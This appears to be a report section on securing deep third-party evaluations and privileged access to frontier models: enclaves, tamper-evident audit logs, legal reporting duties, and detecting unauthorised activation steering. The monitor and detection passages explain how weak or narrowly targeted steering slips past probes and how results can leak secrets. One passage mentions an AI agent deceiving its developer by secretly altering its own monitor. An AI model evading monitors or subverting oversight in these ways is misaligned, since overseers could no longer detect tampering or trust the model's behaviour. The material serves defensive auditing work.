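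CC-DevTools mode turns the counters back on because engineers need them to make programs run faster. NVIDIA's sources conflict on whether this mode keeps the protections on. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that all the encryption stays on, but the slide deck *Hopper Confidential Computing How it Works under the Hood* lists the protections as off, although the driver follows the same paths as before. A developer should assume the protections are off and never load secret weights onto a GPU in this mode.

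It would be easy to use the developer setting by accident. In the CC-On setting, the GPU's driver refuses all work until someone marks the GPU as ready, which normally happens after attestation. In the developer setting, the GPU is ready from the start, which NVIDIA (2025) lists as a known issue, so a program that checks only whether the GPU accepts work would miss the mistake. Attestation catches it because the report identifies the developer setting and the check fails. Even with CC-On, a user can mark the GPU as ready by hand without attesting it, so a GPU's ready status should never count as proof of attestation. The safest design keeps the decryption key for the weights on another machine, which releases it only after checking the attestation report.

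Protection also depends on the GPU's generation. Larkfield's weights take up 140 GB, so they would have to be split across several 80 GB H100s. On Hopper GPUs such as the H100, NVIDIA's protected mode for several GPUs encrypts data travelling between the processor and the GPUs, but not between the GPUs themselves. The newer Blackwell generation encrypts both. NVIDIA doesn't try to stop sophisticated physical attacks, which gives whoever hosts the machine an advantage, so the evaluator's tests are more exposed if Larkfield hosts it and the weights are more exposed if the evaluator does.

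### Keeping the evaluator's tests private

Most proposals for deeper access aim to protect the developer. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that evaluators need protection as well. They define the problem with sets. Let P_M be what the model's owner wants to keep private and R_E what the evaluator requires from the owner. Let P_E and R_M be the same for the other side. A mutual privacy problem exists when both overlaps contain something:

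P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

The evaluator may need activations that the developer considers secret, while the developer may want to watch the tests to be sure the evaluator stays within the agreed limits.

Evaluators have several reasons to keep their tests secret. As with the Commission's prompts, a developer that sees the questions might train on them, even by accident. Tests about weapons or cyberattacks can be dangerous to share. The method may also need to stay private, because a developer that knows exactly how its model will be scored can raise the score without improving the model. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen, whose cars recognised the official emissions test from details such as the position of the steering wheel. An AI developer wouldn't need to detect the test, since it usually knows when one is taking place and controls the model throughout.

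Contracts and promises not to keep logs help, but the evaluator can't verify that the developer honors them. Bucknall and colleagues also point out that a developer who must approve all the evaluator's code learns the evaluator's method. The cryptographic proofs they reviewed, which show that a developer ran an audit correctly, have the same weakness because the developer sees the whole audit.

There is a reasonable case for evaluators telling developers how they plan to test a model. After an early evaluation by the group now called METR, Anthropic said it could have helped the evaluators find more if it had known their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers can instead give evaluators more information about the model. That would have the same benefit in many cases, though evaluators would sometimes have to rediscover what the developer already knew. An evaluator can also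 discuss the general method and keep only the test questions secret.

Trask and colleagues tried to satisfy both sides with PySyft, software that runs code in a hardware enclave only after both parties approve it. Either party can hide parts of its code if a program confirms that those parts call only functions on an agreed list, such as adding or multiplying arrays. None of the listed functions can send data out. An earlier trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute used GPT-2 and a public set of biology questions, so neither side had a real secret to protect.

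In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a pilot in which both sides had real secrets. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, and Singapore's AI safety institute each sent private prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave on Google's cloud. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators couldn't see the weights and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or answers. The evaluators studied only the model's answers, so the pilot provides no evidence about access to activations.

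The pilot also fell short of its own design. AVERI accepted some code that nobody outside Google could inspect, because Google's software used proprietary functions that would have been too much work to replace. Outsiders couldn't reproduce the builds of the enclave's operating system, and a Google service checked the attestation report. Trask and colleagues admit all of this. An enclave is meant to protect its users unless the cloud provider and the chip maker collude. In the pilot, Google was the cloud provider, owned the model and took part in the verification, so AVERI relied on Google's good faith more than the term "double-blind" suggests. A different cloud provider or an independent verification service would have reduced that reliance.

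### What is ready and what is only designed

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper at ICML 2026, proposes a three-part architecture for tests that need a model's internals, such as searches for suppressed abilities or for dangerous knowledge that training failed to remove. An enclave holds the model. An "Evaluation Instrumentation Interface" gives evaluators signals from inside the model without revealing its raw parameters. A controlled exit, or "governed egress pipeline", limits how much anyone could extract through the results.

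The interface would be a standard, which could matter as much as its security. If every developer offered the same commands for reading a layer or computing a gradient, evaluators could write a test once, run it on several companies' models, and compare the results more easily.

The paper describes three deployment layouts that distribute trust differently, so a developer that rejects one might accept another. A developer worried mainly about theft will want the hardware in its own building, while a regulator worried about a manipulated test will want it elsewhere.

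The paper calls only the underlying enclave technology production-ready. It describes the instrumentation layer as a concrete design that someone still has to build and test, and recommends a small pilot facility. The controlled exit is also unproven, since the paper's claim of readiness doesn't cover it.

Pour Demain's experiment suggests that activation capture, at least, is practical. But GLM-5.1's weights are public, so no one had a reason to attack the channel through which results left the secure environment. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes a gap between the secure auditing infrastructure that is possible and what exists.

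Calling confidential computing "production-ready" needs some qualification. ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, says in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that the technology has vulnerabilities and lacks security certifications, but still provides significant defence in depth. This supports using enclaves in addition to other controls, so Larkfield should keep its limits on outgoing data and its checks on evaluators even if the model runs in an enclave.

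### Taking out one number

Suppose an outside evaluator wants to know whether Larkfield's model can internally tell a safety test from an ordinary request. The evaluator has 4,000 private prompts, half of them tests and half realistic requests, and plans to train a simple classifier on activations from layer 40. For each prompt, the classifier takes the activation h at the last token and computes

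p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Here p is the estimated probability that the prompt is a test. Training uses 3,000 of the prompts to find the 8,192 numbers in w and the number b that best separate the two groups. The other 1,000 prompts are used to measure the accuracy.

Before the visit, Larkfield gives the evaluator a mock model with random weights, so that the evaluator can debug the code without using the real model. Both sides then approve the program and request an attestation report. The first report fails because an engineer left one GPU in developer mode while measuring the GPUs' performance. Larkfield restarts the machine in CC-On mode, and the weights and prompts are loaded only after a second report passes.

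The enclave runs the prompts, trains the classifier and finds that it labels 910 of the 1,000 held-out prompts correctly. The exit releases "91.0%" and the enclave shuts down, which destroys the keys to its memory. The activations, about 66 MB in all, never leave the enclave, and neither does w. Because w is a direction in the model's activations, someone could use it as a steering vector to make the model treat a test as real, or real use as a test.

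An accuracy figure measured on 1,000 held-out prompts has 1,001 possible values, so the evaluator could use it to smuggle out at most log₂(1,001) ≈ 10 bits. Even compressed to 35 GB, the weights contain 280 billion bits, so stealing them this way would take about 28 billion runs. But ten bits are enough to reveal the number of layers in the model. A dishonest evaluator could submit a program that reads that number and mislabels prompts until the accuracy encodes it. Larkfield can make this much harder by supplying a standard training program and letting the evaluator provide only labelled prompts. It should also limit the number of runs, because each one could leak up to 10 more bits.

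The same restrictions make the result harder to interpret. A score of 91% has a 95% confidence interval of about 89% to 93%, so sampling error is small, but the classifier might be relying on the test prompts being longer or more neatly formatted. An evaluator in a secure room could check this by looking at the mistakes. With the enclave, the evaluator has to plan the check in advance, for example by also training a classifier on only the prompts' length and word counts. If that second classifier scored 88%, the activations would have added little. The evaluator should therefore request both scores before the run.

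With an ordinary interface, Larkfield could have returned the same two numbers, but it could also have kept all 4,000 prompts and trained the next version of its model on them.

### A system with no way in

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in June 2024, handles AI requests that are too demanding for the company's phones and computers. Its design gives nobody privileged access to a running server, not even Apple's staff during an outage. The servers have no remote login or interactive debugger, and only logs and measurements that Apple specified in advance can leave them. Apple publishes the server software for researchers to inspect, and a customer's device sends a request only to a server that proves it runs a published version. The server deletes the request after answering it.

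Irregular and Anthropic published a white paper on a related idea, using confidential computing to protect both a model's weights and its users' data. But Apple's full rule would hinder a frontier developer more than it hinders Apple, because the developer is still trying to understand its own model.

Most importantly, the developer would lose the ability to investigate unexpected behavior. If a model behaved strangely with real users, engineers couldn't read its activations or replay the requests that caused the problem. They would have to reproduce the failure on a research copy, and some failures occur only in long conversations that nobody would think to test. The developer would also have trouble tracing a criminal's activity across many requests, and outside assessors who need past transcripts would have none to examine.

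Repairs would take longer too. Suppose Larkfield's formality vector turned out to weaken refusals in an untested language. Engineers couldn't change the vector on a running server, so Larkfield would have to approve and publish a new version, restart the servers and wait for them to pass attestation. It could shorten the delay by building in a switch that can only turn steering off.

Some protections would still work. For example, a monitor that reads activations to detect prompt injection can run inside the sealed server, as long as it is part of the published software and releases only an alert. *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* proposes a similar setup, in which an open model in an enclave checks a developer's traffic for agreed-upon dangers and can't report anything else. But such a monitor can only look for problems that someone has described in advance.

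Having to publish the software is another obstacle. Google couldn't open all its inference code to a single trusted evaluator, and a frontier developer may be even less willing to show its code to everyone. The developer could let a few independent reviewers inspect the code and publish only the hashes, but users would then have to trust the reviewers.

The sensible compromise for Larkfield is to apply Apple's rule to the servers that answer customers and keep the steering tool on its research copy of the model. Larkfield would then know less about what goes wrong in real use, so before making the change it should ask some customers for permission to store their conversations.

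## Recording and auditing privileged use

Larkfield's engineers still read and steer activations on the research copy of the model, so someone must be able to check what they did. This requires a log the engineers can't alter and an auditor who compares it with the approvals.

### What the log must hold

An auditor should be able to reconstruct a session from the log closely enough for another engineer to repeat it. A record of one steering session at Larkfield might look like this:

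| Field | Example | What the auditor can check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person or agent | Engineer 4, no agent | Whether this user had permission |
| Approval | A-31, from Engineer 7 | Whether a second person agreed to the work |
| Model version | Hash of the research copy's weights | Whether the session touched the public model |
| Channel | Steering tool | Whether the approval covered steering or only reading |
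| Layers and tokens | Layer 40, all tokens | Whether the engineer stayed within the approved layers |
| Vector or dataset | Hash beginning 9c41 | Whether the file is the approved one |
| Strength | 0.5 | Whether it was within the tested range |
| Duration | 3 March, 10:02 to 10:41 | Whether the approval was still valid |
| Data taken out | 2 MB, with the file's hash and destination | Whether the amount fits the task |

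The server should write a new log entry whenever a setting changes. If an engineer steers at a strength of 0.5 for 39 minutes and at 5 for one minute, recording only the average would hide the minute at 5, which matters most. The server should also log refused attempts, because a run of refusals followed by a success can mean that someone was looking for a gap in the access controls. For an AI agent, the entry should also include the task and the person who assigned it.

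Larkfield should keep a copy of every vector it applies, because a hash identifies a file but doesn't let anyone examine it. Each copy takes only 16 KB per layer. A log full of prompts would be another store of private text, so the log can point to a separate file of prompts that Larkfield deletes on a separate schedule. Larkfield will have to generate all these entries with its own server software, because none of the eight steering libraries in the October audit logged what a plug-in did.

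### Protecting the log from the people it records

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists "logging abuse" among the typical attacks by insiders with privileged access. The defences it lists include separation of duties, approval workflows and key management.

Larkfield separates duties by sending each log entry to a machine that accepts new entries but no edits or deletions. The security staff who run that machine have no access to the steering tool, and the engineers and AI agents who use the tool have no account on the machine.

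The security staff could still rewrite old entries, so Larkfield links the entries in a hash chain:

c(n) = hash(entry n, c(n−1))

The code for each log entry depends on that entry and the code before it. If someone changes entry 40, every code from the 40th onward changes. Larkfield sends the latest code to an outside auditor every hour, so a rewritten log will no longer match the codes the auditor already has.

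A hash chain can't show that an entry was never written. The steering tool should therefore not apply a vector until the log machine confirms it has stored the entry. A broken log machine would then stop steering experiments, which is tolerable on a research copy. On a public server, the failure should block changes but leave the approved settings running.

Code inside the model's own process could also send false entries, so the auditor needs a second record from outside that process. Records of GPU use and network traffic work well. If the GPUs were busy for three hours and the log covers only one, someone must explain the other two. These rules apply to every session except an EU evaluation for which the Commission has ordered the provider to disable logging.

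### A month of sessions at Larkfield

At the end of March, an auditor checks 64 sessions on the research copy against the approvals, comparing the account, dates, channel, model version, layers, file hash and strength for each session. Three sessions don't match. The table shows one matching session, followed by those three.

| Session | Account | Approval | What happened | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
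| 201 | Engineer 4 | A-31, valid 1–14 March | Steered layer 40 with vector 9c41 | Match |
| 207 | Engineer 9 | None | Steered layer 22 for 50 minutes at 2 a.m. | Unapproved session |
| 212 | Contractor | A-28, expired 28 February | Read layer 40 and exported 620 MB | Expired account |
| 219 | Engineer 4 | A-31, valid 1–14 March | Steered layer 40 with vector e07b | Unapproved vector |

The contractor's account is the most urgent because someone may still be using it. Hurel and colleagues treat lingering access and stolen credentials as separate risks, and this session could involve either. It could also be a scheduled job that nobody switched off, or real work under an extension that nobody recorded. Larkfield should immediately disable the account and its API keys, end any open sessions, and only then ask the contractor what happened. At 16 KB per token, 620 MB holds the activations for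 about 38,000 tokens. The company can't get that data back, but it can find out whose text it came from. It should also look for the fault that let the account stay active after its approval expired, since it may affect other accounts too.

Engineer 9's session may have been run by an intruder with a stolen password, an agent working under the engineer's name, or the engineer in a hurry. The auditor should call Engineer 9, because an intruder might answer a message sent to the account. If Engineer 9 didn't run the session, Larkfield should replace the credentials and check every other system those credentials open. Even if the explanation is innocent, the tool should have refused a session with no approval, and Larkfield needs to fix that before it lets anyone steer again.

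The unknown vector may be the least serious finding, because the hash mismatch could come from a one-digit rounding difference. It could also come from an entirely different vector, so the auditor compares the stored copy of e07b with the approved vector. The two have the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.93. This means that e07b has a component about 37% of its own length (√(1 − 0.93²) ≈ 0.37) in a direction that nobody approved, which is too large for rounding to explain.

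Engineer 4 may have rebuilt the vector with better examples, and Larkfield can check by repeating the calculation from the source texts. It should also search the public servers' logs for the same hash. If the vector appears there, engineers should restore the approved setting, save the evidence, identify the affected requests and run the release test on e07b to learn how it affected refusals.

The auditor should also look for approvals with no matching sessions, because these are often permissions that someone no longer needs.

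### Why a check of the weights finds nothing

An auditor can detect fine-tuning by comparing the weight files with a trusted copy, and this evidence lasts until someone replaces the files. Steering does not change the weight files, so an auditor who arrives an hour after a steering session may have only the log as evidence.

While the steering is still active, the auditor can also test for it by sending fixed prompts to the public server and to a trusted copy with the approved settings, then comparing the log-probabilities. Small differences can come from hardware, but large, repeatable ones mean the two are not running the same computation. Because someone could set the server to steer only certain users or topics, the auditor should use an ordinary customer account, and a clean result covers only the prompts tested.

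### Can the model or a monitor detect steering?

Researchers have also tested whether models can detect steering themselves. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told Anthropic's Claude models that researchers could inject "thoughts" into their activations, then added a vector for a concept such as "dust" and asked whether the model detected anything. To pass, the model had to say yes before the concept word appeared in its answer, then name the concept. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) ran similar tests on open models.

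Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, instead trained seven open models to report steering on 500 concepts and tested them on 121 others. A monitor outside the model can also check for steering with a probe, which measures how far the activations lie along a chosen direction. *SteeringFrames* (2026) tested such probes on a model that handles images and text. The study used trained changes to the input, called frames, to push the activations in particular directions.

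| Detector | Steering detected | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.1, not trained for the task | About 20% | 0 in 100 trials |
| Gemma3-27B, not trained for the task | 10.8% | 0% |
| Gemma3-27B with its refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 7.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, trained to detect steering | 95.5% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained to detect steering | 43.3% | 0% |
| Probe on the frame's own direction | 91–100% | 5% |
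| Probe on a random direction | 6–49% (medians) | 5% |

The result for Claude comes from the best layer and strength, which an attacker has no reason to choose. Claude reported random vectors only when they were about as large as a concept vector at four times the usual strength, and even then in only 9 of 100 trials. When Lindsey asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injection, only 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had detected the concept.

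A model can also answer yes for other reasons. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, found that steering Llama-3.1-8B made it more likely to answer yes to any question, including whether the Moon is made of green cheese. The effect on such questions correlated almost perfectly (0.999) with the effect on the question about injected thoughts. Lindsey ran a similar check on Claude Opus 4.1 and found no such bias, so the problem depends on the model. Hahami and colleagues avoided it by asking which of ten sentences had been altered. Training raised a 1-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 9.6%, about chance, to 60.6%, but an 8-billion-parameter model reached only 28.3%.

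Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials that used a prompt to tell the model it was obsessed with a concept, without changing its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported these trials as injected thoughts. They still couldn't tell altered prompts from injected thoughts when given a separate option for each. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) argues that detecting an anomaly can still count as introspection. Whether or not it does, an auditor needs to know if the cause was a strange prompt or someone with access to the server.

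The model's description of the injected thought does little to identify the vector. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) found no false alarms in 80 control trials on a Qwen and a Llama model, but the models often detected an injection and then named the wrong concept, commonly "apple".

### The limits of trained detectors

Training improves detection mainly for vectors like those in the training data. Rivera and Africa's detector for Gemma 2 9B caught 89% to 96% of vectors from several methods based on averages. Vectors from three other methods pointed in quite different directions, and the detector caught only 1% to 9% of them. It caught none of the random vectors, which its training had included as examples to ignore. Ignoring random vectors makes sense for detecting concepts, but a detector for tampering needs to catch them because they can weaken refusals, as Korznikov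 and colleagues found.

Weak steering is also hard to detect. Rivera and Africa give a simple model of how strongly an injected vector stands out from ordinary variation:

signal-to-noise ratio = α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

α and v are again the steering strength and the vector, and Σ describes how the activations normally vary from prompt to prompt. Doubling the strength doubles the ratio, and a vector stands out more if it points in a direction in which activations normally vary little. In the tests on Gemma, detection was near zero at strengths below 1 and above 90% at a strength of 2. An attacker who can get the desired effect with a weak vector may therefore avoid detection.

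The training also damaged the models. Gemma's score fell from 73.9% to 51.1% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and from 82.8% to 13.0% on a test of school mathematics. Without any steering, the trained Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests, up from 1% before training. The five models tested on factual questions became easier to steer toward wrong answers. A provider shouldn't train its public model this way. It could keep the training in a separate adapter and switch it on only for audits, though someone would have to test whether that works on a server that is already being steered.

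### Monitors outside the model

A monitor outside the model avoids these drawbacks but has to read the right direction. In *SteeringFrames*, probes on the right direction worked very well, much better than probes on random directions. The refusal direction normally separated harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly, but with a frame that made the model more compliant, the harmful requests looked harmless along it. A monitor that watched only for harmful requests would have missed nearly all of them when the model was more likely to comply.

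*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (2026) trained monitors to predict whether researchers had added or subtracted a fixed random vector inside Qwen3-14B. The monitors succeeded even though the text contained no clue, which shows that the activations retain evidence of the change. But the monitors had trained on that same vector, and an auditor usually won't have the vector an attacker used.

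*Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) describes a more general approach. Neighbouring layers normally have similar activations, so its monitor raises an alarm when the pattern of similarity differs from that of clean inputs. In the earlier three-number example, formality steering changed (0.3, 0.6, −0.1) to (0.7, 0.5, −0.1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.89, ignoring what the layer itself adds. If the similarity were usually above 0.95, the monitor would raise an alarm, but it would miss steering at half the strength, where the similarity would be 0.96. Approved steering would set off the same alarm, so Larkfield would have to calibrate the monitor with its approved vector switched on.

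### What an alarm is worth

Suppose Larkfield runs a probe with a 5% false-alarm rate on 1,000 requests a day. Without any steering, the probe raises about 50 alarms a day. If someone steers a single request, one more alarm will go unnoticed. If someone steers every request along the direction the probe measures, it will raise at least 910. Probes are therefore much better at catching steering that affects everyone than steering aimed at a few people.

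The model's own reports of tampering are weaker evidence. A model that raises no false alarms in 100 trials could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. Suppose one server in 100 is under unauthorised steering and the model detects it 20% of the time. A report of steering would then have a 6% chance of being correct if the false-alarm rate were 3%, and a 67% chance if it were 0.1%. Nobody has measured the rate precisely enough to tell which figure is closer.

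A "no" from the model means very little, because it misses most injections even in favourable conditions. Asking again may not help, since Lindsey found that some concepts went undetected at strengths where others were detected. The person steering the model might also choose a vector that makes it answer "no". Larkfield should never accept that answer as proof that nothing happened, but it should check the log and the running software if the model says "yes".

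### What California and New York require

Neither state's definition of a reportable incident expressly covers unauthorised steering. California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces in full, requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", including unauthorised access to, modification of or theft of a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury. The law defines a weight as a numerical parameter, adjusted during training, that helps turn inputs into outputs.

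A steering vector calculated by subtracting averages doesn't fit that definition. A vector trained and built into the model might, and fine-tuning clearly changes weights. But even a secret change to the weights counts under this heading only if someone is hurt. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, amendments narrowed some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm".

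The law's other three categories could cover the consequences of steering. One is harm from a catastrophic risk, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight and that causes more than $1 billion in damage. Another is loss of control of a model, causing death or injury. The third covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This category might cover an AI agent that secretly changed its own monitor, but it would not cover an engineer who made the same change.

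New York nearly adopted a broader rule. The RAISE Act, as introduced, counted a critical failure of "controls limiting the ability to modify a frontier model" as a safety incident, along with unauthorised use of the model. That text, on the New York State Senate's website, required evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, but not that anyone had been hurt, so it could have covered a serious case of steering. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* shows the same wording in the bill that passed in June 2025.

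The governor signed the bill that December after negotiating changes with lawmakers, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending bill from the New York State Senate (2026) replaced the earlier definition with California's. New York's version takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report, compared with 15 days in California. Both states require notice within 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

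Both laws also require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer, including by insiders. Here too, the wording covers weights but not activations.

Larkfield would not have to report any of the three findings on the facts so far, and it may be too small for either law to apply, since both cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It should still set its own rule that any unapproved change to the public model's weights, activations or safety filters is an incident, which staff must report to the security team the same day, whether or not anyone was harmed.

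### Testing the controls

When an audit finds no violations, Larkfield can't tell whether nobody broke the rules or the auditor missed something. One way to find out is to plant violations. A manager who doesn't work on the audit runs an unapproved session on the research copy, applies a harmless vector with an unknown hash, or withholds a log entry. Beforehand, the manager gives someone outside the team a sealed description of the planned violation, so that nobody can later pass off a real violation as a test. Larkfield then measures whether the auditor finds the violation and how long it takes. Monitors need to be tested the same way, with vectors of several kinds and strengths.

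Finding a few planted violations doesn't show that an auditor is reliable. If the auditor finds all ten, the true detection rate could still be as low as 74%, at 95% confidence. Finding thirty out of thirty would raise that lower limit to about 90%. The violations also have to vary in kind, because an auditor who always finds expired accounts may never notice a substituted vector.

In a revocation drill, the company withdraws one person's access without warning the engineers who run the servers, then times how long each channel stays open. The drill should include sessions already in progress, API keys, scheduled jobs and AI agents that the person started. If the steering tool blocks new sessions within a minute but an agent keeps working until its key expires the next morning, the revocation was not complete until then. Larkfield should also rehearse removing a vector from the public service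 and use fixed prompts to confirm that the model's log-probabilities have returned to their approved values.

Outside reviewers should choose which sessions to examine and check the hash chain against codes they received at the time. They also need the approvals, the stored vectors and the records of GPU use, because an internally consistent log can still be incomplete. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Illinois will require large developers to have annual independent audits from 1 January 2028. Those audits will check compliance with the law, so a developer that wants its steering records examined should write that into the auditor's contract. The contract should also let the auditor plant a violation that nobody at the company knows about in advance.
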